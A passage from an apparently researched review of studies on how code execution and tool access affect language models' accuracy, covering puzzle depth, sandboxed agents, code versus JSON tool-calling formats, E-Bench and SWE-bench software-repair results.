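| 127 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 127 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |
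| 255 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors ended four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with tools at 255 terms. Counting those runs as failures lowers its score only to 88%. The accuracy of small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, collapsed sooner and was close to chance by 31 terms. With tools, the reasoning version of the larger model was nearly perfect.

The researchers call the number of known terms "depth", and describe the result as a collapse of reasoning. "Reasoning" is a loose term here, because the prompt supplies every earlier term and the method never changes, so greater depth only adds more exact bookkeeping. But this makes the puzzle a good test of what an interpreter contributes.

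Code execution could have helped in three ways. The agent loop gives a model extra turns to revise its answer, writing code may lead it to think about the problem better, and running the program may itself help. To separate these explanations, Koplow and colleagues let the two Qwen3 reasoning models use tools to solve a step with 31 known terms. They then gave the models the next step, with 32 known terms, and told them they could no longer run code. The successful program and its output stayed in the context, and each model could revise its first answer three times.

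Without execution, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, even though the models had a program that had just worked and three chances to revise. The 4-billion-parameter model got 0.2% right at first and none after its revisions, and the 30-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.4%. With 500 trials per attempt, 0.2% is one correct answer and 0.4% is two.

This is good evidence for execution, but the test was unfavorable to the other two explanations. Both models were already close to guessing at this length without tools, so a modest benefit from thinking in code might show up only on shorter puzzles. The models also made their revisions without the results and error messages that running code supplies. Such feedback mattered in a companion test with 127 known terms, where the larger model often needed only one run but the smaller one had to run and repair its code several times.

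### The same program, run or imagined

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, more directly separated writing code from running it. They tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, on forty kinds of algorithmic task, from arithmetic to route planning. In one condition, the model reasoned in prose and was not allowed to write code. In another, it wrote a Python program and then worked out in text what the program would return. In the last, the researchers ran that same program in Python.

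Reasoning in prose scored 17.21%, having the model simulate a program scored 17.37%, and running the same program in Python scored 48.84%. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. In 33.08% of all cases, Python got the right answer and the model's simulation did not, while the reverse happened in 1.61%.

Unlike the withdrawal experiment, this one could have shown a benefit from writing code without running it, because the models sometimes succeeded in text. It showed none. The bakery problem of Gao and colleagues did not settle whether writing a program helps before anything runs, but for these tasks and models, at least, the program was useful only because something could run it.

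Execution didn't fix bad programs. About 70% of its failures were wrong answers rather than crashes or timeouts. The gain also varied widely by task. On the hardest optimization problems, running the program raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7%, but on five kinds of task, including sorting and scheduling, every condition scored zero. Python can sort a list with one command, so those zeros may come from a problem with the format or the grading. Such a problem would lower all three scores but wouldn't explain the gap between them.

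Stronger models gained less from execution. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored 41.4% when it predicted the result of the code and 54.0% when Python ran it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.4% and 77.5%, but each score covers fewer than half of the 350 problems, and the two sets of problems differ slightly. These smaller gains are compatible with the frontier models' collapse on Koplow and colleagues' puzzle, because a strong model can reliably trace a short program in text but needs the interpreter once the program runs for long enough.

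### Which tasks should gain

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) divides symbolic problems into planning, which means setting out the quantities and how they relate, and execution, which means working through the plan to an answer. An interpreter takes over only the execution, so it should help most when the plan is short to write but takes many steps to carry out, and every step has to be exact. Examples include searching thousands of cases, simulating a process and tracking many values. It should help less with a sum that the model can already do reliably in text.

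Running code should help in a second way on tasks with checkable results. Lin and Xu point out that a test or a proof checker lets a model discard a wrong attempt using very few tokens, instead of building on it. Similarly, in program repair, running the tests shows whether an edit worked.

An interpreter should add little when a task is hard because it requires recall or judgment. It can't supply a missing date unless it has a source to search. A program also can't decide whether an apology sounds sincere, because nobody knows how to write that judgment as a list of exact steps. Sinha and colleagues similarly note that reasoning is often too fuzzy to turn into a tool.

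A search engine would help with the forgotten date, and the random-oracle argument does apply there. But finding the text may be the smaller part of the benefit. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning enabled agents with a text-search tool to solve multi-step tasks they could not solve before, and that the improvement came mainly from their reasoning rather than the searching itself.

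Lin and Xu's own experiment only partly supports this prediction. They compared Qwen3-8B working in text with a version they had trained to use Python, giving each model 256 attempts at 512 very hard competition problems. The Python version solved 82.0% of the problems at least once, and the text version solved 68.4%. Only the Python version solved 15.4% of the problems, and only the text version solved 1.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well suited each problem was to standard computation. As expected, Python helped most with the best-suited problems, but it added about 9 percentage points even on the most abstract ones.

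One of their examples suggests how running code helps. Asked for the largest number λ with a certain property, the model guessed √3 from a simple case. It then used Python to find the roots of several other equations, and finally argued for the bound algebraically. The quick experiments helped the model decide what to argue for, though no program could have produced the argument itself. It is unclear how much of the 9-point difference comes from such experiments, because the Python version had extra training and the text version in this comparison did not.

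## Do the gains reach beyond calculation?

Code can do part of a task even when the task as a whole isn't mathematical. For example, a program could count the characters in the three sentences about medieval history. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, tested how widely this applies. Their study, LLM-in-Sandbox, compared seven models with and without access to a computer in six fields other than programming.

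### Seven models with a plain computer

The computer was a container, an isolated virtual environment with a shell and internet access. It came with Python and basic scientific libraries but no chemistry or medical software, so models had to install any they needed. Except in the long-document test, both conditions had the same limit of about 65,000 tokens per problem, so any gains from the computer were not due to a higher token limit.

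The tests were the 2025 AIME, 650 undergraduate physics problems, 450 multiple-choice chemistry questions, 500 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 questions about very long documents, and 300 requests with constraints that a program can check. The table shows the gain from tools on each test in percentage points.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
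|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

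GPT-5 gained 10.1 points in mathematics but fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine. The six stronger models scored lower in four of their 36 comparisons, so Cheng and colleagues overstate their results when they write that strong models gained consistently in every field. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored lower in four of six fields, including mathematics, where it fell from 46.0% to 32.5%. It took almost twice as many turns as the others and did much less in them.

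Many of the smaller differences may be chance, since the margin of error is roughly five or six points in physics, chemistry and biomedicine if the two runs are treated as independent. All seven models gained in physics, so the benefit there is probably real even though most of the individual gains are close to the margin. There is no good evidence of a benefit in biomedicine, and GPT-5's loss there is just large enough to be hard to dismiss as chance.

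The instructions may have contributed to that loss. The basic system prompt required models to write and run code, and to compute their answers rather than write one such as "A" directly into a program. This suits a physics problem, but recognizing a disease from a description of a patient involves little that a program can compute. Cheng and colleagues made small changes to the prompt for each field, so its effect on the medical questions is uncertain. They also found that models took the fewest turns in biomedicine, 6.5 on average, and concluded that the models were not making full use of the computer, though it may not have been much help on these questions.

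The large gains in following instructions are closely related to calculation. The test scores only whether a response meets its constraints, and a program can find most failures by counting words or comparing letters. The gains show that code helps models meet constraints that a program can check, but the test doesn't measure whether the writing improved.

### What the models did with the computer

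Cheng and colleagues sorted the models' actions into three behaviors: fetching outside resources, managing files, and computing. They identified these by searching the commands for patterns such as a package installation, a text search or a long loop. The six stronger models computed in 43.4% of mathematics turns. Fetching was most common in chemistry, at 18.4% of turns, while the long-document questions mainly involved managing files.

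In the recorded run of the chemistry task with compound names, the model assembled its own tools. In turn 1, it installed RDKit, a standard chemistry library, which failed to load because of a conflict with another library. By turn 8 it was installing Java instead. It looked up the latest release of OPSIN, the library that converts the names, in turn 12, installed a packaged version in turn 14, and ran it in turn 18. Nobody had told it that OPSIN existed or how to recover from the RDKit failure.

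Access to a computer added little to the strongest models' chemistry scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about one point or less, perhaps because they already scored between 77% and 83% from memory and reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 22,000 tokens per chemistry question with the computer and 3,600 without it.

Across all six fields combined, the computer cut token use by 16% to 51% in the four models the study measured. The whole saving came from the long-document tasks, where the documents stayed in files instead of filling the prompt. In the other five fields combined, token use rose by about 17% for MiniMax-M2, 19% for Kimi K2, 140% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and almost 490% for Qwen3-Coder. Some of the gains in those fields may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than from the computer itself. In mathematics, however, Kimi K2 gained 4.2 points while its token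 use fell from 25,700 to 14,900 per problem.

### Training with a computer can improve answers without one

Cheng and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models by reinforcement learning inside the container, using general questions about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and other texts. They stored the texts as files so that the models had to find and read them. For comparison, they trained the same two models on the same questions in text alone.

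After training in the container, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% in mathematics with the computer, up from 32.5%. Its score without the computer also rose, from 46.0% to 51.0%, while text-only training brought it to 48.5%. Across the six fields, container training raised this model's scores without the computer by 1.5 points on average, while text-only training lowered them by 0.3. For Qwen3-Coder, both kinds of training raised the average by about 1.2 points, so the evidence that container training improves these scores more than text-only training does comes from one small model.

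The researchers attribute the gains to habits of organizing and checking work, which the models learned from seeing the results of their actions on the computer and kept when working in text. Phrases such as "let's verify" rose from 20 to 37 per response in the smaller model's answers but hardly increased in Qwen3-Coder's. This fits the explanation, though counting phrases can't establish that better checking caused the higher scores. By contrast, Bai and colleagues' model came to rely on its interpreter and did much worse without it, so training with tools can evidently either raise or lower a model's text-only score.

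### Ordinary models with code against reasoning models

If running code improves reasoning in general, it might replace some of the expensive training that produces reasoning models. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tests this with four models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. It compares each one with a text-only reasoning model from the same developer. The pairs are not perfectly matched. For example, it compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking, which is from a later generation.

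In their method, CodeAdapt, the model works in an agent loop of up to ten turns and can mix prose with Python. Its prompt also includes two worked examples that it wrote itself. To get these, the researchers gave it five practice problems per task and let it attempt each one six times. They took the three best attempts at each problem and tested how well each attempt, used as an example, helped the model solve the other four problems. They kept the two most helpful. This took about 90 runs per task and cost less than $25 per model for all the tasks.

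The eight tasks included writing under constraints, reading comprehension, correcting typos, logic puzzles and AIME problems. The study's headline averages weight every problem equally, and more than half of the problems come from the two instruction-following tasks. The table instead weights each task equally.

| Ordinary model | Prose | Code | Prose with examples | Code with examples | Paired reasoning model |
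|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 44.7 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 70.1 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.6 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.8 | 51.9 | not tested | 66.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 33.2 | 40.2 | not tested | 61.2 | 57.7 |

With code and examples, three of the four ordinary models beat their reasoning counterparts, which had neither. This uneven comparison shows that ordinary models can score far higher than they do with text alone, but not that code helps more than reasoning. On the AIME, the reasoning models averaged 71.8%, and the ordinary models with CodeAdapt averaged 48.8%.

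Code by itself added much less, under two points on average across the four models. It raised scores on four tasks and lowered them on the other four, including all three language tasks. Zhang and colleagues' ablation on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that the examples and the code depended on each other. For DeepSeek V3, code alone added 5.9 points and examples alone 5.4, but together they added 25.4. The code condition, unlike the prose condition, allowed several turns, so part of the difference between them may come from the chance to revise.

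Countdown, one of the puzzles, shows the interaction clearly. The model has to combine the numbers from 1 to 10, using each exactly once, to reach a given target. A program can do this quickly if it searches sensibly. Without examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 36.8% of these puzzles in prose and 27.4% with code, a loss of about 9 points. With examples, it solved 38.9% in prose and 98.9% with code, a gain of 60 points once the model had seen how to use the interpreter.

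The contribution of code is less clear on language tasks. Gemini corrected typos better with examples in prose (82.2%) than with examples and code (72.4%), while DeepSeek V3 did better with code. In reading comprehension, Gemini rarely wrote code, and its scores with and without code did not differ significantly. By contrast, it did about 80% of its reasoning on logic puzzles in code.

CodeAdapt also used fewer output tokens than the reasoning models, by 10% for Qwen 3, 43% for DeepSeek, 54% for Qwen 2.5 and 81% for Gemini. It used fewer than the same code loop without examples too, probably because the models made fewer failed attempts. These figures exclude input tokens, which increase with the examples and with each turn.

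### When the calculation is not the hard part

Even a field that involves many calculations can gain little from a code interpreter. For *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 436 problems from thirteen textbooks, mostly on the atmosphere. They compared having a model write a Python function, which a computer then ran, with having the model work out the answer in prose. A model could repair code that failed to run, but could not revise a wrong answer.

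Three models were tested both with code and in prose, each with its reasoning mode on and off. The gain from code ranged from −1.4 to +3.0 points and averaged about one. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6% with code and 95.6% in prose. About half a point of that gap came from seven prose answers that were cut off by the output limit. Prose used about 1.5 times as many tokens as code over a full run.

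The grading probably helped models that reasoned in prose, because it accepted any answer within 5% of the correct value, so small arithmetic errors often didn't matter. Most of these problems also require only a short calculation once the model has the right formula, and writing a program does not give the model that formula.

The exceptions are problems that need many repeated steps. In one, the task is to find the diameter of a particle that moves through an electric field as easily as a smaller one with less charge. The diameter appears on both sides of the equation, so the solver has to guess a value, check it and refine it. For a particle with two charges, the answer is 151.6 nanometers. A program found it by narrowing the range a hundred times, whereas GPT-5.5 without reasoning made a single estimate in prose and answered 178.7. With reasoning, it answered 151.7, which was close enough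 to pass. Code was not reliably better even on this problem, since five of the six configurations solved it in prose and only four with code, judged by the majority of three runs.

Code can also help a model apply the formula it has written. In a problem about moisture near a cloud droplet, models sometimes wrote a law with a minus sign but left the sign out of their answer. They kept the sign in 14 of 18 runs with code, but in only 6 of 18 in prose.

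Neither condition protects against a wrong choice of method. One problem describes smoke spreading on a completely overcast night. DeepSeek-V4-pro treated the air as stable because it was night, although thick cloud keeps the ground from cooling and makes the air neutral. GPT-5.5 wrote that it was using the required coefficients but then used others. Sixteen configurations each attempted the problem three times. All 48 attempts ran code, and only 2 succeeded.

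Ran and colleagues also found that models scored 12 to 27 points higher on the same calculation problems when they could choose from four options than when they had to compute the answer, even after corrections for guessing and faulty answer keys. Models that calculated a wrong result often picked the option closest to it. Cheng and colleagues' chemistry and biomedicine tests were multiple-choice, so they may have hidden some of the benefit of exact computation.

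### Humanity's Last Exam

Several developers have published scores with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, some with images, on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The tools include more than a code interpreter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, lists web search, web page fetching and code execution.

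Anthropic measured the Claude scores in the table and took the GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores from published results. The DeepSeek scores come from DeepSeek's model card, as recorded in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain (points) | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
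| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18% |

Every model gained, and none was near the maximum score, which had made the AIME results hard to interpret. Tools removed a much smaller share of errors here than Python did for strong models on the AIME. Access to a search engine and an interpreter evidently does not fix most of these models' errors, at least as the models use them.

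Mythos 5 gained less than Mythos Preview by either measure, but it also had a smaller token budget. According to a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens with tools and condensed its history along the way. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to 1 million tokens and did not condense its history. The smaller budget may explain some or all of the smaller gain, so the result may not mean that stronger models need tools less.

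Comparisons between developers are even weaker evidence. DeepSeek's model gained the most from tools and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had led it by 7 points without them, but DeepSeek's model card does not describe the tools. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that published lists often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions.

None of these pairs separates the effect of search from the effect of code execution. Many of the questions require specialized facts, which an interpreter can't supply, so search may account for much of the gain. A third run with code execution but no web access would show how much the interpreter adds on its own. Anthropic tried to keep models from looking up the answers by blocking sites known to discuss the exam, and by marking an answer wrong if a review showed it came from such a source.

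## Does it matter whether a model acts by writing code or by choosing from fixed commands?

The comparisons so far test a model with tools against the same model without them. A model can also call the same tools in two different formats. In one, each request names a command from a fixed list and fills in its arguments, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data. In the other, the model writes a program that calls the commands as functions. The model has tools either way, so any difference between the two scores comes from the format rather than from having tools.

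### One task in two formats

Suppose a player of an online game asks an agent to delete every friend on their list who has not played with them in the last 30 days, has a closeness score below 200 and has no special relationship with them. The game offers commands for listing friends, looking up shared matches and deleting a friend.

If there are 40 friends and 12 of them qualify, the fixed format takes 53 calls: one to get the list, 40 to look up matches and 12 to delete. Many current models can send independent calls together, which could reduce the number of turns from 53, at one call per turn, to three. The model still has to write all 53 calls and read 40 match records.

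As a program, with simplified names, the same job is a single action:

```
for friend in list_friends():
    inactive = not matches_with(friend, days=30)
    if inactive and friend.closeness < 200 and not friend.relationship:
        delete_friend(friend)
```

The computer still runs 53 commands, but the model writes each command's name only once. The match records stay in the program's variables and never enter the model's context. Nobody built a command for deleting inactive friends, so the model in effect made one by combining three others. It could also import a statistics library that the game's designers never thought of.

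The drawback of writing code is that the model commits to the whole plan before it sees any results. The program crashes if the game stores the closeness score under another name, and it deletes the wrong friends all at once if the condition is wrong.

### CodeAct and its two tests

Earlier systems had used generated code to control robots and game characters. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed code as a general format for agents' actions, which they called CodeAct. They compared it with JSON and plain-text commands in 17 models.

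The first test used API-Bank, a set of requests that each need just one call, so the ability to loop over calls or combine them could not help. Code had little overall advantage, and the results depended on the kind of model. Open models did badly with JSON. Llama 2 13B got 8.5% of calls right in JSON, 37.3% in plain text and 38.1% in code. Closed models did well with JSON, perhaps because their developers had trained them on it. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with code.

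For the second test, the researchers wrote 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning and finance, most of which need several calls to several tools. The same GPT-4 model solved 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text commands and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed fewer turns with code, an average of 5.5 against 7.7 with text. Since this model was worse at writing single calls as code, the lead of about 20 points for code must come from the ability to combine several calls in a program.

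Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. The nine closed models averaged 38.4% with code and 29.4% with JSON, though Claude Instant did 11 points worse with code. The eight open models averaged 4.6% with code and 4.0% with JSON, which is too low to show much about which format suited them.

This test can't separate the benefit of combining tools from that of saving turns, because runs ended after ten turns and each turn allowed only one action. A task that needed twelve separate calls was impossible with JSON but might take two turns with code. The average number of turns is also a poor measure of efficiency, because failed runs often used all ten, so solving more tasks in itself lowers a format's average.

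### The format has to suit the model

Models have since had much more training in both formats. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models on 309 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether models write correct calls. The models averaged 78.6% with JSON and 77.0% with code. Eleven did as well or better with code, gaining 4.3 points on average. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, largely because they wrote the characters "\n" where their programs needed a real line break. The functions in this test only return their own arguments, so it measures how well models write calls, not how well they use the results.

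Using a command's results is harder in code, because the model must write the program that handles them before it has seen any. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 119 simulated office tasks. When the prompt described what each command returns, code raised the success rate over fixed commands by 13.4 percentage points for a Qwen model and 19.3 for a Nemotron model. A Gemma model gained 2.5 points, which could be chance. Without those descriptions, the Qwen model did almost as well with code as before, but Gemma solved only 66.4% of the tasks with code, against 86.6% with fixed commands, and Nemotron solved 16.0%, against 36.1%. A comparison that omits the descriptions may make code look worse than it is.

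### E-Bench with and without a code tool

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. The friend-list request above comes from one of these tasks. A run succeeds only if it leaves the database in exactly the right state. In one condition the models could only call the products' own commands directly, and in the other they could also write Python that called those commands.

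Most of the paper's main percentages for the code condition are consistent with a total of 284 tasks rather than 323, so the main comparison between conditions may cover two different sets of tasks. A comparison in the appendix avoids this problem by scoring twelve models on the same 265 tasks in both conditions.

| Model | Commands only (%) | With code tool (%) | Gain (points) | Turns, commands only | Turns, with code tool |
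|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.0 | 59.1 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| Hy3 | 49.6 | 62.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 48.3 | 60.5 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.5 | 47.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.3 | 79.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.6 | 69.9 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7 | 59.4 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.6 | 45.5 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
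| GPT-5.5 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5 | 75.8 | 4.3 | 12.9 | 9.7 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 48.6 | 50.7 | 2.1 | 25.7 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 2.0 | 30.4 | 9.9 |

All twelve models gained, by 7.9 points on average, but the models that saved the most turns did not gain the most. Grok 4.5 and Seed 2.1 Pro, which tend to make few calls at once, saved about 20 and 14 turns per task but gained only two points each. The four models with the largest gains saved between 0.4 and 2.5 turns. If saved turns were the main reason for the higher scores, models that saved more turns should have gained more, though twelve models that differ in many other ways are not enough to settle the question.

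Zheng and colleagues also sorted each model's tasks by how often it used code in its three attempts. Where a model never used code, its score and number of turns were almost the same whether or not the tool was available. Where it used code in some attempts, average success rose from 52.5% to 57.7%. Gains were large where it always used code, and these were the tasks that needed the most calls without it. The models chose when to write code, so these results don't show what would happen if they had to use it on every task. Gemini 3.5 Flash used code on every task and Claude Opus 4.8 on 99% of them, which left little to compare for those models.

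Code helped most on tasks that involve filtering by several conditions (10.6 points) and least on those that depend on an exact threshold or limit (7.6 points). The researchers conclude that code helps with computation more than with reasoning, but a three-point difference between overlapping categories is weak evidence for that. The tasks also favor code, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them with a code tool and direct access to the database, and the researchers discarded those that a weak model solved easily.

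Writing a program doesn't help a model that misunderstands a command. The friend-list task also asked for one friend to receive a star. In a recorded run, Hy3 made 46 calls over ten rounds and set the star backwards, as if the friend had starred the user. It later set the correct star but did not clear the first, and the run failed because of that extra change.

### Coding agents with a single tool

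Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, taking fixed commands away from two commercial programming agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. One version of each agent kept its usual commands for reading, searching and editing files, another had a shell but no editing commands, and the third had only a tool for running Python and shell code. Each version attempted each of 93 computation tasks and 100 software repairs three times. The table compares the code-only version with the cheaper of the other two.

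| Tasks | Agent | Change in success (points) | Change in cost | Cost change statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% | yes |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% | no |
| Software repair | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% | no |
| Software repair | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% | yes |

Success hardly changed in any of the four cases, but the effect on cost depended on the task and the agent. Claude Code had to write every file edit as a script instead of using a short editing command, and its output on repairs grew by about 40%. Most of its extra cost came from repairs that at least one of the three versions failed to solve. On repairs that all three solved, the cost difference shrank to 4.1%.

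Codex saved money on the same repairs, although it queried the model about 18 times per repair in both versions. A single script could do several lookups and trim the results, so the model had less to read. The Codex results are somewhat less certain because the researchers could only instruct the agent not to use its editing command, whereas they could switch the commands off in Claude Code. Their logs show that Codex rarely used it anyway.

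All three versions of each agent could run code, so the experiment measures what the fixed commands add to code execution, not what code execution itself adds. Adding the commands barely changed the success rate. The design of such commands has mattered more for some other models and scaffolds in software repair.

### Wider actions or saved turns?

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the effect of saving turns alone, because it held the possible actions nearly constant. It tested three models with different sets of tools on the same 65 software repairs, with ten attempts at each. Agents that acted only through Python solved about as many problems as agents with only a shell, but took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens. The researchers inspected 100 of the Python actions and found that 97 did something the shell agents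 could also do. The weakest model was less consistent with Python, solving a problem in all of five attempts 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% with the shell.

Writing code can also raise success without saving turns. *GeoJSON Agents* (2025) compares the two formats in otherwise identical systems for analyzing map data and reports 97.1% accuracy with code and 85.7% with fixed commands. The code version needed slightly more turns (1.35 against 1.27).

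Together with the E-Bench results, this suggests that most of the gain in success comes from the wider set of actions, which lets a model loop over every item, filter exactly and combine commands. Taking fewer turns mainly reduces the cost.

That division doesn't hold when an agent runs into a limit. The CodeAct test allowed only ten turns, so saving turns could decide whether a task was possible. In Patel and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every required call when a task needed up to 70 at once, but never all of them when it needed 100. When it could write a program, it made all 100 calls every time. In Rai's study, a list of 2,000 commands was too long for the Qwen model's context, so the model solved none of ten tasks in the fixed format. With code, it could search the list, and it solved nine.

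Large results can fill the context in the same way. In *ProgAgent*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) enlarged the databases behind a set of tasks without changing the tasks. As the databases grew about sevenfold, the share of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% to 42% with fixed commands. It stayed above 90% with programs, which kept the data in variables. The result for programs is partly due to how the tasks were selected, because the researchers had kept only those that this model could sometimes solve with programs at every database size. The fall with fixed commands is better evidence because the selection did not require it.

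In one robot experiment, writing code let a current model complete a task while reading much less. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed a bowl, both with fixed commands and with code. With fixed commands, it received three camera images after every movement and used 17 model calls, 33 images and 816,000 tokens. With code, it grouped several movements into each program and requested images only when it needed them, using 6 calls, 5 images and 156,000 tokens.

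The size of each share remains uncertain. Measuring it would require letting a model loop and compute freely while still counting every command as one turn, which none of these studies did.

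## How much do agents gain over one-shot answers in repairing software?

The measured gain from using an agent in software repair depends on which files the text-only model is given. One early agent solved more than nine times as many tasks as the same model did when a simple text search chose its files. A later agent solved half as many tasks as a text-only model whose prompt held nearly the whole program.

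### SWE-bench and its retrieval baseline

Most of the evidence comes from *SWE-bench* or its variants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built this benchmark of 2,294 repair tasks from twelve popular Python projects. They searched about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, for accepted ones that resolved a reported problem and added tests. The model receives the problem report and a copy of the project from before the change, and must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and add. Grading software applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. The patch must pass all of these tests, some of which failed before the human repair and passed after it, while the others check that the rest of the program still works.

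The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the average human repair changes 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. Jimenez and colleagues used a retrieval baseline for text-only models. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks the files by the words they share with the problem report. The top files go into the prompt, and the model gets one chance to write the patch.

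Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks this way, and the later Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79%. The scores were low partly because the search, with room for 27,000 tokens, missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens put more of the right files in the prompt, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%. Even when given exactly the files that the human repair had changed, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

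The patch format also caused failures. Only 47% of Claude 3 Opus's patches and 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's could be applied to the code. An agent that edits the files directly avoids this problem, so part of its advantage does not come from running code.

Most later studies use two smaller sets. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 of the more self-contained tasks, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 that software engineers checked by hand.

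### From 3.8% to 12.47%

In 2024, the best score on the full benchmark rose from 3.8% to 12.47% with SWE-agent, a scaffold that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues describe in *SWE-agent*. This well-known jump also involved a change of model, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4 Turbo. The paper includes fairer comparisons that keep the model the same.

| Model | Tasks | Retrieval baseline (%) | Agent with plain shell (%) | SWE-agent (%) | SWE-agent's gain over retrieval (points) | Ratio |
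|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | All | 1.31 | not tested | 12.47 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | All | 3.79 | not tested | 10.46 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 2.67 | 11.00 | 18.00 | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Lite | 4.33 | not tested | 13.00 | 8.7 | 3.0 |

Claude 3 Opus scored higher than the other model in the one-shot test but lower as an agent, so the one-shot scores did not predict which model would do better with tools.

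For Claude 3 Opus, most of the gain may come from finding the right code. When Jimenez and colleagues showed it only the lines that the human repair had changed, with 15 lines on either side, it solved 9.4% in one shot. As an agent that had to find those lines itself, it solved 10.5%. With the same help, GPT-4 solved only 3.4% in one shot, far below its score as an agent, though the two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4.

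Testing an agent with only a Linux shell separates the effect of the agent loop from that of the command design. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.00% of the Lite tasks this way, so the loop and the shell together added about 8 points to the retrieval baseline. SWE-agent's own commands added another 7 points. The paper's introduction gives this last gain as 10.7 points, but it compares SWE-agent, which had seen a worked example, with a shell agent that had not. When neither had seen the example, SWE-agent scored 16.3% and the shell agent 7.3%, a difference of 9 points.

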